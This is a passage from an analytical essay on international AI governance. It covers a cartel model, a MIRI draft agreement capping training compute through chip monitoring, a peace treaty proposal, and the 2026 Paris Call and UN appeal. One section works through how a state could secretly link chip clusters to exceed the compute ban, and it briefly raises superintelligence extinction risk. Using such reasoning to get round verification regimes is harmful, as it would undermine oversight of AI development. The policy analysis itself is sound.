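If AGI could produce a decisive weapon, a member of the cartel might gain more by cheating than by complying. Vaynman and Volpe assume that AGI will not give its first owner a decisive advantage. The cartel is therefore a plausible way to manage the slow, competitive spread of AI that Horowitz and Weisiger expect, but it would fail in the world Aschenbrenner describes.

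Armed forces are also moving away from separating military AI from civilian AI. The US strategy relies on leading commercial models, largely because companies have already paid to develop them. Claude Gov shows that a supplier can maintain a separate version for government. Making that version recognisable to a Chinese inspector would be much harder, and neither the US nor China has an obvious reason to do this first.

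### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose counting chips to avoid part of the inspection problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other states would join over time.

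The draft limits the total number of computing operations that go into training a model:

- Up to 10^22 operations: no approval needed
- Between 10^22 and 10^24: allowed with approval and monitoring
- Above 10^24: banned

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would stop new training runs on the scale of those used for models already public in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

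To verify the limits, intelligence services and police would find existing AI chips and move them into monitored sites, while inspectors tracked new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, the time needed to reach the ban would be:

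10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

They could reach the lower threshold in about two weeks. A government that secretly linked 250 such groups could in theory reach 10^24 within a week, using about $125 million of chips. Slow connections between the sites would delay this, but a determined state could afford the project.

Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. If they became three times as efficient every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a training run of 10^24 operations would after four years achieve what had once taken 81 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes chips harder to monitor. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because a few people with a new idea are easier to hide than a chip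 factory.

States that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt their projects. Such protective actions would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but with the advantage that governments would know in advance, from published limits, which projects might provoke them. But if Russia refused to stop, disrupting its work could mean attacking a nuclear power, which might start a war.

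Scher and colleagues say that the United States and China do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and offer their draft as a goal to build up to in stages. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so neither country has much reason to stop alone. They also admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, that it would create some risk of authoritarian rule, and that inspections might expose secrets.

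The agreement was meant to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, but that process had arguably begun by late 2026. The agreement could still prevent the step to superintelligence, on which most accounts of a decisive weapon depend. It would do little to limit current military uses, since armies could keep the models they have and continue to train small targeting programs well below the limits.

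### A treaty against war

Carayannis and Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty that addresses the reason for building weapons. States would formally end existing conflicts, including those that stopped without a peace treaty, such as the Korean War, and commit not to start new ones. A separate convention would cover cyberweapons and AI. They hope the treaty would make peace the normal expectation, both for governments that build a superintelligence and for the system itself.

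Carayannis and Draper's proposal does not require anyone to distinguish a military model from a civilian one. They think a superintelligence might become dangerous through government-ordered changes that turn a peaceful system into a weapon. Governments that no longer expected to fight would also have less reason to order such changes.

But the UN Charter already forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and many have broken that rule. Germany, Italy and Japan renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and within about a decade all three were attacking other countries. Inspectors can count missiles or chips, but they cannot check whether a government intends to keep the peace. If a powerful state broke the treaty, the others would have to tolerate it or use force themselves. The treaty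 would be most useful as a statement of aims alongside verifiable agreements.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

The newest international commitments require much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so each signatory can decide when a test is appropriate. Shared alerts could still warn other companies about faults like those behind the break-ins of 2026.

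Two weeks later Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal does not oblige any government to negotiate. He had earlier set a 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but none was in force by then.
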